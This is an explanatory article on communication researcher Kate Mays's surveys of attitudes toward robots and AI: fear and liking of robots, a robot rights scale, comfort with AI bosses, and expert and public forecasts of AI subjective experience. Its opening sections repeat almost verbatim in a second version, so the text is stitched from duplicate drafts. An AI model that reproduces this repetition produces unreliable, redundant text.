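# Kate Mays on public and expert beliefs about AI sentience

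## Kate Mays and her research on attitudes toward robots

Kate K. Mays is a communication researcher at the University of Vermont who studies what people think of robots and artificial intelligence (AI). In her robot research, people answer questionnaires or take part in online experiments, reporting how human a robot seems to them, how much robots frighten them, or what rights they think robots should have. She and eight co-authors also surveyed AI researchers and American adults on whether AI systems will come to have experiences of their own. They first posted the survey in June 2025.

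There is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the report of that survey, call the task notoriously difficult and point out that experts disagree even on how to define what they are looking for. People form beliefs about it anyway. Those who wrongly believe a machine feels may grow attached to a product and protect it needlessly, while those who fail to recognize real feeling may mistreat something that can suffer. Mays's studies can show what people are ready to believe about machines and grant to them, and which people are readier than others, but not which machines feel, since a majority can be wrong about that.

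### Career and work on public deliberation

Mays received her doctorate in emerging media studies from Boston University in 2021. From 2017 to 2020 she worked there as a research assistant to James Katz, a professor in the same field who co-wrote much of the research described below. After a year of teaching at Boston University and a postdoctoral year at Syracuse University's Autonomous Systems Policy Institute, she moved in 2023 to the University of Vermont, whose *Kate Mays* page lists her as an assistant professor of community development and applied economics.

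Mays's research starts from a concern about who has a say in how AI develops, since AI is spreading and is hard to understand, especially for the people it stands to affect most. She asks how its development can follow the public's values, and she studies how public and expert opinion could inform technology design and policy.

Besides using surveys, researchers can bring a small group of citizens together, brief them, and let them debate. In October 2023 Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse, and the Center for New Democratic Processes held the Public Assembly on High Risk AI, which Brookings describes as the first national deliberative event on AI in the United States. The organizers paid forty randomly selected residents to meet online over eight days, hear from experts, and discuss risk, accountability and possible harms in four areas, which George Washington University's *Public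 Opinion on AI* lists as administrative, health, search and face recognition systems. In *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, Zhang (2024) wrote that they held the assembly because a few powerful people make nearly all the key decisions about AI behind closed doors. Mays presented on the subject at Brookings in December 2023 with Zhang, Sarah Atwood and Kyle Bozentko, and she still works with Syracuse on deliberative research into attitudes about AI risk and policy.

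Sentience was not among the assembly's four areas, but the method still matters here. A poll records the opinion a person has when asked, and many people will never have had an opinion on robot rights or machine feeling before. Mays's robot studies all collect unprepared opinions like these, which might change a good deal after eight days of briefing and argument.

### Social robots, experience and moral consideration

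Mays works in human-machine communication, the branch of communication research that treats machines as partners in communication, as when a person talks to a chatbot, and not only as channels between people, like a telephone. Early experiments in this line of research found that people follow social rules with ordinary computers. Participants were polite to them and responded to cues of gender and team membership.

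A social robot is built to interact with people, not only to do physical work. *Social Robots and Society* gives the example of Paro, a robot that looks like a baby seal and responds to the person handling it. The chapter also cautions against using "robot" and "AI" interchangeably, since a robot vacuum cleaner has very limited AI and a chatbot is AI without a body. The distinction matters for Mays's work, which began with robots and has moved toward AI in general, because findings about one may not apply to the other.

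Subjective experience means experiencing the world from one's own point of view, so that there is something it is like to be that being. Dreksler and colleagues told their respondents that it includes perceiving, such as seeing and hearing, as well as feeling. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A creature that saw colors but whose experiences never felt good or bad would have subjective experience without sentience.

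To give a being moral consideration is to count its interests for its own sake when making a decision that affects it. Someone who brings a dog in from the rain because it is miserable is doing this, but someone who brings a robot in because it was expensive is not. Dreksler and colleagues cite a body of psychological research in which people's judgments of the moral status of animals, and even of robots, depend strongly on whether they think the being has experiences.

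Mays's robot studies measure liking, fear, perceived human-likeness and willingness to grant rights, all of which are related to belief in sentience. But none of these measures can show whether people hold that belief, because a person can like a robot, or want it to have legal representation, without thinking that it feels anything.

### Fear of robots and liking for them

Mays's measure of fear goes back to a survey by her supervisor. Katz and Halpern (2014), in *Attitudes towards robots suitability for various jobs as affected robot appearance*, asked 878 college students which occupations robots were suited for and looked at whether the answers changed with a robot's appearance. They ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of one underlying attitude.

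Katz and Halpern found three attitudes, which they named Robot-Liking, Robotphobia and Cyber-Dystopianism. The last is roughly a gloomy view of what digital technology will do to society. The occupations also fell into three groups: social companionship, surveillance and personal assistance. Students who scored high on Robot-Liking tended to find robots suitable for companionship and surveillance, while those who scored high on Robotphobia tended to find them unsuitable for all three groups of occupations.

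The questions about fear of robots and the questions about liking them did not merge into a single factor running from warm to hostile. A person can apparently find robots appealing and unnerving at once, which is a reason to measure fear and liking separately, as Mays later did.

Attitudes also differed with the students' gender, religion, confidence with technology, and use of virtual reality and avatars. *Religiosity and Attitudes Towards Robots* (2024) cites the survey as pioneering because research on robots has otherwise largely overlooked religion, and reports the survey's finding that more religious students were more fearful. These are all correlations among college students, who are younger than the general population and probably more at ease with technology. The survey doesn't show whether fear leads people to reject robots in a job, or whether a prior idea of what robots are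 leads to both the fear and the rejection.

Mays took up these measures as a doctoral student. In 2019 she presented a conference paper with Sarah Krongard and Katz, "Robots revisited", on robotphobia and cyber-dystopia in a changed AI landscape. She then used robot phobia as one of the predictors in "AI as a boss?", her national survey on AI in positions of authority.

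## Kate Mays and her research on attitudes toward robots

Kate K. Mays is a communication researcher at the University of Vermont who studies what people think of robots and artificial intelligence (AI). In her robot research, people answer questionnaires or take part in online experiments, and say how human a robot seems, how much robots frighten them, or what rights robots should have. She and eight coauthors also surveyed AI researchers and American adults about whether AI systems will come to have experiences of their own, and first posted the results in June 2025.

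There is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything. In their survey report, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) call the task notoriously difficult and note that experts disagree even on how to define subjective experience. People form beliefs about it anyway. Those who wrongly believe a machine feels may grow attached to a product and give it protection it doesn't need, while those who wrongly believe it doesn't may mistreat something that can suffer. Mays's studies can show what people are willing to believe about machines and grant to them, and which people are more willing than others. They cannot establish which machines feel, since a majority can be wrong about that.

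### Career and work on public deliberation

Mays received her doctorate in emerging media studies from Boston University in 2021. From 2017 to 2020 she worked there as a research assistant to James Katz, a professor of emerging media studies and her co-author on several of the studies below. After a year of teaching at Boston University and a postdoctoral year at Syracuse University's Autonomous Systems Policy Institute, she moved to Vermont in 2023. The University of Vermont's *Kate Mays* page lists her as an assistant professor of community development and applied economics.

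Mays worries about who gets a say in AI's development, because the technology is spreading and is hard to understand, especially for the people it stands to affect most. She studies how that development can follow the public's values, and how public and expert opinion could inform the design of technology and the policy around it.

Besides running surveys, researchers can brief a small group of citizens and have them debate an issue. In October 2023 Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse, and the Center for New Democratic Processes held the Public Assembly on High Risk AI, which Brookings describes as the first national deliberative event on AI in the United States. The organizers paid forty randomly selected residents to meet online over eight days, where they heard from experts and discussed risk, accountability and possible harms in several uses of AI. George Washington University's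 *Public Opinion on AI* lists these uses as administrative, health, search and face recognition systems. Zhang (2024) explained in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that the assembly was needed because a few powerful people make nearly all the key decisions about AI behind closed doors. Mays spoke at Brookings that December with Zhang, Sarah Atwood and Kyle Bozentko on "assembling public perspectives on AI", and she still works with Syracuse on deliberative research into attitudes about AI risk and policy.

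Sentience was not on that list of uses. The difference in method still matters, because a poll records whatever opinion a person has when asked, and many people will never have had an opinion on robot rights or machine feeling before. Mays's robot studies all collect unprepared opinions like these, which eight days of briefing and argument might change a good deal.

### Social robots, experience and moral consideration

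Mays works in human-machine communication, the branch of communication research that treats machines as partners in conversation, like chatbots, and not only as channels between people, like telephones. Earlier experiments found that people follow social rules even with ordinary computers, including rules based on politeness, gender and team membership.

A social robot is built to interact with people, not only to do physical work. *Social Robots and Society* describes a well-known example, Paro, which looks like a baby seal and responds to the person handling it. The same chapter warns against using "robot" and "AI" interchangeably. A robot vacuum cleaner has very limited AI, and a chatbot is AI without a body. Mays began by studying robots and has moved toward AI in general, and findings about one may not apply to the other.

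Subjective experience means experiencing the world from one's own point of view. It includes perceiving, such as seeing and hearing, as well as feeling. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A creature that saw colors but never felt anything good or bad would have subjective experience without sentience.

Giving a being moral consideration means counting its interests for its own sake when making a decision that affects it. Someone who brings a dog in from the rain because the dog is miserable gives it moral consideration, while someone who brings a robot in because it was expensive does not. Dreksler and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people's judgments of a being's moral status depend strongly on whether they think it has experiences. This is true for animals and even for robots.

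Mays's robot studies measure how much people like or fear robots, how human-like they find them, and how willing they are to grant them rights. These attitudes are related to belief in sentience, but none of them can stand in for it, because a person can like a robot or want it to have rights without thinking that it feels anything.

### Fear of robots and liking for them

The measure of fear that Mays uses goes back to a survey in Katz and Halpern (2014), *Attitudes towards robots suitability for various jobs as affected robot appearance*. Katz and Halpern asked 878 college students which occupations suited robots and looked at whether the answers changed with a robot's appearance. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of one underlying attitude.

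Katz and Halpern found three attitudes, which they named Robot-Liking, Robotphobia and Cyber-Dystopianism. Cyber-Dystopianism is roughly a gloomy view of what digital technology will do to society. The occupations also fell into three groups: social companionship, surveillance and personal assistance. Students who scored high on Robot-Liking tended to find robots suitable for companionship and surveillance, while those who scored high on Robotphobia tended to find them unsuitable for all three groups of occupations.

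A person can apparently find robots appealing and unnerving at once. The questions about liking robots and the questions about fearing them did not form a single factor running from warm to hostile, as they should have if fear were simply a lack of liking.

Attitudes also differed with the students' gender, religion, confidence with technology, and use of virtual reality and avatars. *Religiosity and Attitudes Towards Robots* (2024) reports that more religious students were more fearful of robots, and calls the survey pioneering because research on robots has largely overlooked religion. These are all correlations among college students, who are younger than the general population and probably more at ease with technology. The survey cannot show whether fear leads people to reject robots for a job, or whether some prior idea of what robots are leads to both the fear and the rejection.

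As a doctoral student, Mays returned to these attitudes in "Robots revisited", a 2019 conference paper with Katz and a third author. Her national survey on AI in positions of authority, "AI as a boss?", also reflects her interest in the predispositions people bring to questions about machines.

### Robots' features and respondents' traits

Mays's dissertation, *Humanizing robots?* (2021), examined how much a robot's appearance and status affect how people perceive it socially. Designers who want people to warm to a robot can change its face, voice or role. Mays had reason to expect either hostility or warmth, because popular culture has portrayed robots as threats to human primacy for decades, while research on other technologies suggests that people will treat robots socially.

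Mays and James Cummings, a communication researcher at Boston University, then compared how robots' characteristics and people's own characteristics relate to "humanization," which they use to mean thinking of robots as social and human-like. In *The Power of Personal Ontologies* (2023), they measured humanization by how much participants liked a robot, how human-like they found it, and what rights they thought it should have. They varied the robot's gender, how human its body was, and its relational status, meaning its standing toward the people it deals with. They also recorded participants' past experience with robots, sense of competence with technology, and personality.

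Participants' traits influenced humanization more than the robots' features did. People who had met robots in real life or felt competent with technology humanized them more. People with a negative view of robots in the media humanized them less, as did people with a strong internal locus of control, the conviction that what happens to them depends on their own actions. The "personal ontology" in the title is a person's idea of what sort of thing a robot is, such as a tool or a kind of companion. Mays and Cummings conclude that, at present, this idea has more influence than the technology on whether someone humanizes a robot.

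Fear of robots followed much the same pattern. In *Authentic impediments*, Mays (2024) varied a robot's human-likeness, gender and status in an online experiment with twelve combinations (2 × 2 × 3). None of these features had a statistically significant effect on robophobia, her term in this paper for anxiety about robots. Beliefs about robots predicted it best. These included impressions absorbed from the media and whether participants saw robots as moral, as having agency (the capacity to act on their own) and as a threat to human identity (what sets people apart from machines). Participants were also more fearful if they had a more internal locus of control, were more neurotic (prone to worry and low mood) or felt less competent with technology.

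So people who feel at home with technology humanize robots more and fear them less, while people who feel in charge of their own lives humanize them less and fear them more. Perhaps people who feel in charge are wary of a machine that acts by itself, but the studies didn't test the reason for the association. The agreement between the two papers is weaker support than it looks, because they varied the same three features, measured several of the same traits, and may well draw on the same participants. If the participants are the same, the second paper does not independently confirm the first.

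Comparing features with traits is also difficult because Mays controlled the features but could only measure the traits. A difference between two versions of a robot would have been an effect of the robot. With traits, the cause is less clear: people who have met robots may humanize them because of the meeting, or they may have sought out robots because they already liked them. Some predictors of fear are also very close to fear itself. Someone who agrees that robots threaten human identity has already expressed anxiety about robots, so a high robophobia score would be unsurprising.

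The null result for the robots' features should also be read with caution, because an online experiment can show or describe a robot but cannot put one in the room. Participants do not hear it move, find it standing too close, or have a month to get used to it. A human-like body may matter much more at home than on a screen. Mays found that these features, presented online, did not shift people's fear, which leaves open how living with such a robot would affect it.

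Even so, the finding complicates a common expectation about AI sentience. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that people may become more inclined to attribute mental states to AI systems as those systems grow more human-like in behavior and capability. If attitudes depend mostly on the person, a more human-like design might change fewer minds than expected. Humanization could still rise for two reasons. First, Mays and Cummings varied looks and social position, and fluent conversation is a much stronger cue than either. They had presented a study with nearly the same title as the dissertation by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Second, contact with robots was one of the traits associated with humanizing them. If contact is a cause, humanization could rise simply because more people deal with such machines, whatever they look like.

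### Rights and duties for robots

Willingness to grant robots rights was only one component of humanization, and Mays also built a separate questionnaire to measure it. She first presented the questionnaire in 2022 as the Perceived Robot Rights Entitlement scale, then published it with Cummings and Katz as *The Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale* (2024). Mays, Cummings and Katz note that philosophers and lawyers disagree over whether robots could have rights at all. They argue that because no accepted moral or legal rule settles this, public attitudes should be an important part of the discussion, and that few studies had measured them.

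The argument holds if it is about legitimacy, because a legislature that must decide under disagreement has reason to know what citizens would accept. It would fail if it claimed that public opinion reveals a robot's moral status, since one can object that a robot either deserves rights or does not, however the public votes. Mays and colleagues don't need to make that claim.

To build the scale, Mays and colleagues wrote a pool of statements, collected answers on a seven-point scale and ran an exploratory factor analysis, which doesn't require deciding in advance which statements belong together. The method models each answer as a weighted sum of a few hidden attitudes plus a remainder specific to that statement. The weights, or loadings, show which statements reflect which attitude, and researchers usually drop a statement that loads weakly on every attitude or strongly on several. Mays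 and colleagues kept thirty statements and found three factors, which they named rights, responsibilities and capabilities. These factors correlated with related measures as theory would predict.

| Factor | Subject | What the statements cover |
|---|---|---|
| Rights (19) | Work and property | Pay for work, income from creations, copyrights and patents, trade unions, free time |
| | Law and politics | Suing over crimes, legal defense, citizenship, voting, jury service, holding any views |
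| | Partners and family | Consent to a partner, marriage or partnership with other robots, adopting other robots |
| | Control over itself | Access to its own code, a say in updates, choosing improvements, guarding its internal states, deciding when to turn off |
| Responsibilities (5) | Conduct toward others | Honesty and fairness, peacefulness, good treatment of all beings, respect for human life and for all life |
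| Capabilities (6) | What people may build | Robots that outdo humans in lifting, seeing, speed, jumping or thinking, and robots that move like people |

Although the nineteen rights range from free time to jury service, they form one factor, which means that someone who supports one of them more strongly than average tends to support the others more strongly too. People may still support some of the rights more than others.

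Outside reviewers have assessed the scale for the HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University collection of questionnaires on human-robot interaction. Their entry, *Robot's Rights and Responsibilities Scale* (2025), finds that it meets eleven of thirteen guidelines, or 85%. These include reporting the full initial set of statements, running a further test of the factor structure, and reporting reliability and validity. The scale fails on sample size because Mays and colleagues had fewer than ten respondents for each initial statement, and with so few, chance patterns in one sample can affect which statements are grouped together. The reviewers also judged that the final statements do not capture the concept as Mays and colleagues defined it. They did not explain why, but the definition refers to attitudes to "robot rights entitlement", and eleven of the thirty statements concern something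 else.

Dreksler and colleagues cite Mays and colleagues among several earlier studies that found strong support for giving robots or AI systems responsibilities, moderate support for protecting them, and the least support for granting them social and political rights. The statements themselves help explain the gap. People give up nothing by agreeing that robots have a responsibility to respect human life, and many respondents may simply mean that manufacturers should build safe robots. Letting robots vote, however, would dilute everyone else's vote. Strong support for responsibilities is therefore poor evidence that people see robots as moral agents, let alone as beings with feelings.

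The humanization study gives the best indication of who would grant robots more rights, since rights were part of what it measured. People with real-life experience of robots and confidence in their own technical competence were more generous toward robots, while people with an internal locus of control were less generous.

Support for a right need not come from a belief in sentience either. De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2021) point out in *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* that people commonly ascribe moral rights to animals, while organizations have legal rights, such as owning property and entering into contracts. Companies have these legal rights even though they feel nothing, so a respondent who would let a robot hold a patent may be comparing it to a company rather than an animal. Only one of the nineteen rights statements mentions a robot's "internal mental states", and none is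 about whether people may hurt a robot.

The statements also refer only to "robots", without specifying a kind, so one respondent may picture a vacuum cleaner while another pictures an android from a film. The 2025 survey of AI researchers and the public removed part of this uncertainty. Its questions covered some of the same duties, including behaving with "integrity, honesty, and fairness", but respondents were told to suppose that they were confident the AI system had subjective experience.

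## The national survey on AI as assistant, colleague and boss

In *AI as a boss?*, Mays, Lei and colleagues (2021) asked how comfortable Americans would be with AI in roles that carry more or less power over them. Researchers studying new technology usually ask questions such as whether people find it useful and easy to use. Those questions miss much of what matters about AI, because people can usually decide whether to buy a phone, but an employer or a court may use AI on them whether they like it or not.

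### Comfort with AI in eight roles

Mays and colleagues surveyed 2,254 US adults online in February and March 2019 through the company Qualtrics. They set quotas for gender, age, race, income and education to make the sample resemble the US population. But everyone in it was willing to take online surveys for pay, so they may be more comfortable with technology than other Americans.

Respondents read a short definition of AI agents as smart computers that make their own decisions and act on them. They then imagined an AI agent as a country leader, town mayor, company leader, manager, work advisor, co-worker, personal assistant and therapist, and rated their comfort with each role on a five-point scale. Mays and colleagues adapted the list from a survey by the telecoms company Ericsson. They dropped an item about uploading your own mind and becoming an AI because it made people in a trial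 run doubt that the survey was serious.

Respondents were less comfortable with AI in more powerful roles. At least 70% were uncomfortable with an AI as country leader, mayor, company leader or manager, compared with 58% for a work advisor and 47% for a co-worker. Assistant was the only role for which more respondents were comfortable (39%) than uncomfortable (36%).

The definition may have lowered all these ratings, because it stresses that AI acts on its own. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither (*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, 2025). Autonomy made AI seem more threatening than sentience did. Everyone in the 2019 survey read the same definition, so it can't explain why they preferred an AI assistant to an AI mayor. But they rated all eight roles in a row, and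 an AI co-worker may look better to someone who has just pictured an AI president.

Mays and colleagues next ran a factor analysis to see whether the eight ratings reflected one attitude or several, and found two. They called the first AI in power, which covered the country leader, mayor, company leader and manager. The second, AI as peer, covered the co-worker and assistant, and they added the work advisor although it fit less closely. The therapist didn't clearly belong to either group, so they left it out. Therapists and advisors have some power over people, though less obviously than managers do, and Mays and colleagues suspect they might find a third group with a better questionnaire.

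The two factors are less distinct than their names suggest. The first accounted for 72% of the variation in the ratings and the second for another 13%, barely more than one question's share out of eight. People who were comfortable with AI in one role were generally comfortable with it in the others.

### Control, communication and comfort

To find out which people were more comfortable, Mays and colleagues concentrated on two traits, locus of control and communication apprehension. People with an internal locus of control feel in charge of their own lives, while people with an external one attribute more to chance and other outside forces. This trait also appears in Mays's robot studies. Communication apprehension is anxiety about talking to other people, including in future conversations. The survey measured it separately for groups, meetings, one-to-one conversations and speeches.

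They also measured confidence with technology, robot phobia, extraversion and neuroticism, and ran a regression for each kind of comfort. Each regression estimates how comfort differs with one trait among people who are alike on the others. The results below are standardized coefficients (β). A β of −0.29 means that people one standard deviation higher on a trait were on average 0.29 standard deviations less comfortable.

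| Trait | AI in power (β) | AI as peer (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal locus of control | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Apprehension: speeches | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Apprehension: one-to-one | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Apprehension: meetings | 0.12 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Apprehension: groups | 0.03 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Confidence with technology | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Robot phobia | −0.15 | −0.27 |
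| Extraversion | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Neuroticism | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Older age | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Being a woman | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.08 |

Together with income and education, these traits accounted for 24.9% of the variation in comfort with AI in power and 19.6% for AI as a peer. For AI in power, the largest contribution was 15.7 percentage points from locus of control and communication apprehension, which reflect a person's feelings about control and other people. For AI as a peer, it was 10.3 points from confidence with technology and robot phobia, which reflect feelings about machines.

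Some earlier research had linked an internal locus of control to a more positive view of computers. Mays and colleagues suggest that AI is different because it acts by itself, and that people who feel in control of their lives may see it as a threat to that control. Experiments by Pauketat and colleagues support part of this explanation, since describing an AI as autonomous made AI seem more threatening. But the explanation also requires that autonomy bother people more when they have a strong sense of control. The 2019 survey could not test this because everyone read about the same autonomous AI.

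It also had no human boss for comparison, and people who feel in charge of their lives may dislike the thought of any boss. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues made such a comparison in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*. They asked 432 US adults how the parties should behave in relationships such as supervisor and assistant, or teacher and student. Some judged pairs of humans, and others judged a human paired with a superintelligent AI. In nearly every relationship, participants wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI, even when the human was the AI's student. People therefore seem to object to AI authority in particular, but this doesn't explain why those with an internal locus of control object more.

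Nervousness about talking to others mattered more for AI in positions of power than for AI co-workers and assistants. This fits poorly with the idea that nervous people are simply relieved to deal with a machine. It also fits poorly with a similar, tentative suggestion from Mays and colleagues, that people don't regard AI as a stand-in for a human and so don't bring their usual anxiety to it. If the attraction were avoiding human conversation, nervousness should matter most for co-workers and assistants, whom people talk to every day, and least for mayors and national leaders, whom most people never meet. The largest coefficient was for fear of giving speeches, which an AI boss would do little to relieve.

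Careless answers may have produced some of these associations. Someone who ticks boxes at random will average near the middle of each scale. Most respondents rated AI in power below the middle and their own control above it, so random answers would look like a weak sense of control and unusual comfort with AI. Mays and colleagues included two attention checks, which probably removed some careless respondents but not all. Carelessness explains less of the association with fear of speeches, because the average score on that scale was close to the middle.

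Mays and colleagues suggest that people who are confident with technology may understand AI better and rely less on frightening stories about it, but they measured only how competent people felt. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which reports on a national survey from the summer of 2026, gives a reason to doubt that confidence reflects understanding. In that survey, 82% of daily AI users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but daily users averaged only 49% correct on a test of 12 statements about it, compared with 48% for the whole sample. Cause and effect may also be reversed, since people who already like AI may use more technology and become confident as a result.

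The paper's abstract says women and older people were less comfortable with AI in various roles. Both regressions support this for age, although the differences are small. The gender difference is significant only for AI as a peer, so the tables don't support the claim that women are warier of an AI boss than otherwise similar men. Women may still have been less comfortable with AI in power before Mays and colleagues adjusted for other traits. Age, gender, income and education accounted for 4.4% of the variation when they were the only traits in the regression, which is more than their small final coefficients would suggest.

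### What respondents thought AI lacked

After the AI questions, respondents could comment freely on the subject. Mays and colleagues received 842 comments and kept 482 after removing those that were nonsense or off topic.

The questions about roles did not mention feeling or sentience, but commenters brought up both. Some wrote that AI cannot have feelings, empathy or compassion, and others that it cannot be sentient or have a soul. Commenters also said it lacked common sense, morals, wisdom and life experience.

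Many of these objections were about particular jobs, especially leader, therapist and mentor. One person opposed giving AI authority in business, schools or government because AI agents "do not have the ability to feel the same emotions as humans". Commenters were more comfortable with AI doing calculation, translation, manufacturing and "non-feeling" jobs, or setting out options for a person to choose from. This may be why the therapist fit neither group of roles. An AI therapist has little formal power, but the job seems to require the empathy that commenters thought AI lacked.

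Some people, then, see the ability to feel as a qualification for authority over others. The later survey on subjective experience followed up on this idea by asking which jobs require such experience. It's hard to say how common this view was in 2019, because Mays and colleagues describe the kinds of comments they received but don't count them. People who fill in an optional box may also have stronger opinions than those who leave it blank.

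These commenters might still reject an AI boss that they believed could feel. People may dislike the idea first and look for a reason afterwards. Others objected for reasons unrelated to feeling, such as job losses, hacking, programmers' biases and the threat to human uniqueness. One refused to use self-checkout at the grocery store because it had replaced a worker. In the experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, describing an AI as sentient also made it seem more autonomous, but had no consistent effect on how threatening AI seemed. People might see a boss that can feel as kinder, or only as harder to control.

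A few commenters welcomed AI in government, the police or the military because they distrusted the people now in charge. This points to another possible reason for the link with locus of control. People who feel that others already run their lives may see less to lose if a machine takes over.

### Later surveys of AI in authority

Mays, Katz and another researcher later surveyed 1,150 US adults from April to June 2021, using the same definition of AI. This time they asked how comfortable people were with AI managing whole areas of work, such as surgical teams and supermarkets, and making personnel decisions. Average comfort was below the midpoint of the five-point scale for every item. Among personnel decisions, respondents were most comfortable with AI setting work schedules (2.67) and least comfortable with it firing people (2.04).

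People with an internal locus of control were again less comfortable, and people who felt competent with technology were more comfortable. The demographic results changed, with men more comfortable than women with every kind of AI management and age making no difference. The survey came before ChatGPT, and the researchers suggest treating it mainly as a historical reference point. They wondered whether people with a strong sense of control would become more comfortable with AI once it was an everyday tool like a phone.

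For *AI humanizers, pragmatists, skeptics*, Mays and Novozhilova (2026) asked 601 people what AI should be able to do and sorted them into three clusters by their answers. Humanizers expect empathy and social interaction from AI, pragmatists expect cognitive abilities, and skeptics prefer AI that has few human-like traits and sticks to tasks. People's cluster and how threatening they found AI both helped predict how enthusiastic they were about AI in different roles.

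This complicates the 2019 comments, where people rejected AI for some jobs because it lacked feeling. Skeptics would rather AI had few human-like qualities, so making it more empathetic might put them off further. Humanizers don't necessarily believe that AI is sentient, because the clusters reflect what people want from AI, not what they think it already has. The boundaries between clusters may also be less sharp than the names imply, since cluster analysis can divide people into groups even when their attitudes differ only by degree.

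In March 2026, only 15% of Americans were willing to have a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule, while 80% were unwilling, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The survey reached 1,397 adults by random phone dialing. Men (15%) and women (14%) were about equally willing, and there was no significant gender difference for AI in power in 2019 either. Willingness was highest in households with incomes under $50,000, at 20%, compared with 11% to 13% in higher brackets, perhaps because people with less money can't be as choosy about who supervises them.

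The Rutgers survey asked 5,154 adults about decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. For each of these, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision. More would let AI assist, but only 34% would allow this for hiring and 26% for parole. Most people were unwilling to give AI authority even though 72% of the sample had used at least one major AI tool.

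Quinnipiac's 80% can't be compared directly with the 70% or more who were uncomfortable with an AI manager in 2019, so it doesn't show that opposition has grown. Someone can be uncomfortable with an AI manager and still be willing to take the job. The 2019 scale also had a neutral midpoint, while Quinnipiac asked people to choose between willing and unwilling. Mays and colleagues didn't specify the manager's duties, whereas Quinnipiac mentioned tasks and schedules. Quinnipiac also asked its question after several others about AI and job losses. The 2019 survey recruited paid volunteers online, while Quinnipiac called random phone numbers. Any of these differences could move the result by several points.

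Measuring a trend requires asking comparable samples the same question at different times. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports surveys from before and after the boom, in which people became less accepting of AI decisions. Its definition of AI covered systems already in use and their obvious further developments, which is more modest than the self-directed computers of the 2019 survey. Quinnipiac University has also repeated some of its questions, and the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

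## The survey on AI subjective experience: design, forecasts and detection

In 2019 a few commenters volunteered that AI cannot feel. Five years later Mays worked on a survey that asked people about this directly. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposed the survey. Noemi Dreksler managed the project and is the paper's corresponding author, and Mays helped design the survey and write the paper. Sebo and the philosopher David Chalmers, another co-author, also co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* argues that AI systems may become conscious in the near future. Mays did not co-write it, and the survey results do not show what she herself believes.

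### The two samples and the definition

Dreksler and colleagues ran the survey from 8 to 30 May 2024. To recruit AI researchers, they emailed a random selection of people who had published in 2022 at leading machine learning conferences or in a leading journal. Of the 9,407 who received the email, 582 (6.2%) answered at least the first question.

The low response rate is less worrying because the email invitation mentioned only AI. Had it mentioned conscious machines, people enthusiastic about the subject might have been more likely to reply. Those who replied may still differ from those who didn't. Of the respondents, 68% were 35 or under, 78% worked or studied at universities, and 85% were men. Probably few of them build the most advanced models.

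The survey recruited 838 US adults for its public sample through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample resembled the population in sex, age, ethnicity and politics. Twelve people failed an attention check and one left before reaching it, so the revised paper of November 2026 analyzes 825. The first version, from June 2025, gave the sample size as 838, and later work such as *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) still uses that number. The recruitment criteria did not include education, and 57% had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the share among US adults.

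Partway through the survey, all respondents read the same definition of subjective experience: the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, with seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain as examples. They could reread it at any time by hovering over the term.

### When respondents expect subjective experience

Dreksler and colleagues asked for forecasts in two ways, and each respondent saw only one. In the fixed-date version, people gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024 and would exist in 2034 and 2100. The table shows each group's median answers and the range covering the middle half of its answers.

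| Year | AI researchers: median | Middle half | Public: median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 0–10% | 5% | 0–25% |
| 2034 | 25% | 5–60% | 30% | 7–60% |
| 2100 | 70% | 30–95% | 60% | 24–95% |

The two groups gave similar answers on average. None of the differences between their averages for these years was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which sets a stricter threshold when many differences are tested. Answers varied far more within each group. For 2100, the median among AI researchers was 70%, but a quarter of them gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 95% or more.

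In the fixed-probability version, people named the years in which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median year for 50% was 2050 in both groups. This version had no "never" option, so people who thought AI subjective experience was impossible still had to enter a year. A few may have entered a very distant year to express that view, but Dreksler and colleagues excluded years from 9999 onward as outliers.

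To compare the two versions, they fitted a curve of probability over time to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. By 2100, the average was 77% among people who had named years and 65% among people who had given probabilities. For 2025, the first group's average was lower, at 4% compared with 20%. Perhaps people asked for a probability today type 5 or 10 to avoid sounding certain, while people asked for a year naturally think of one in the future.

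No curve fitted the answers of 109 respondents. In the fixed-date version, the average for 2100 was 59% in the original answers but 65% in the curves, so the people left out were probably more doubtful than the rest.

Everyone, whichever version they saw, also estimated the chance that no AI system will ever have subjective experience. The median was 10% among AI researchers and 25% among the public. The groups did differ significantly on this question.

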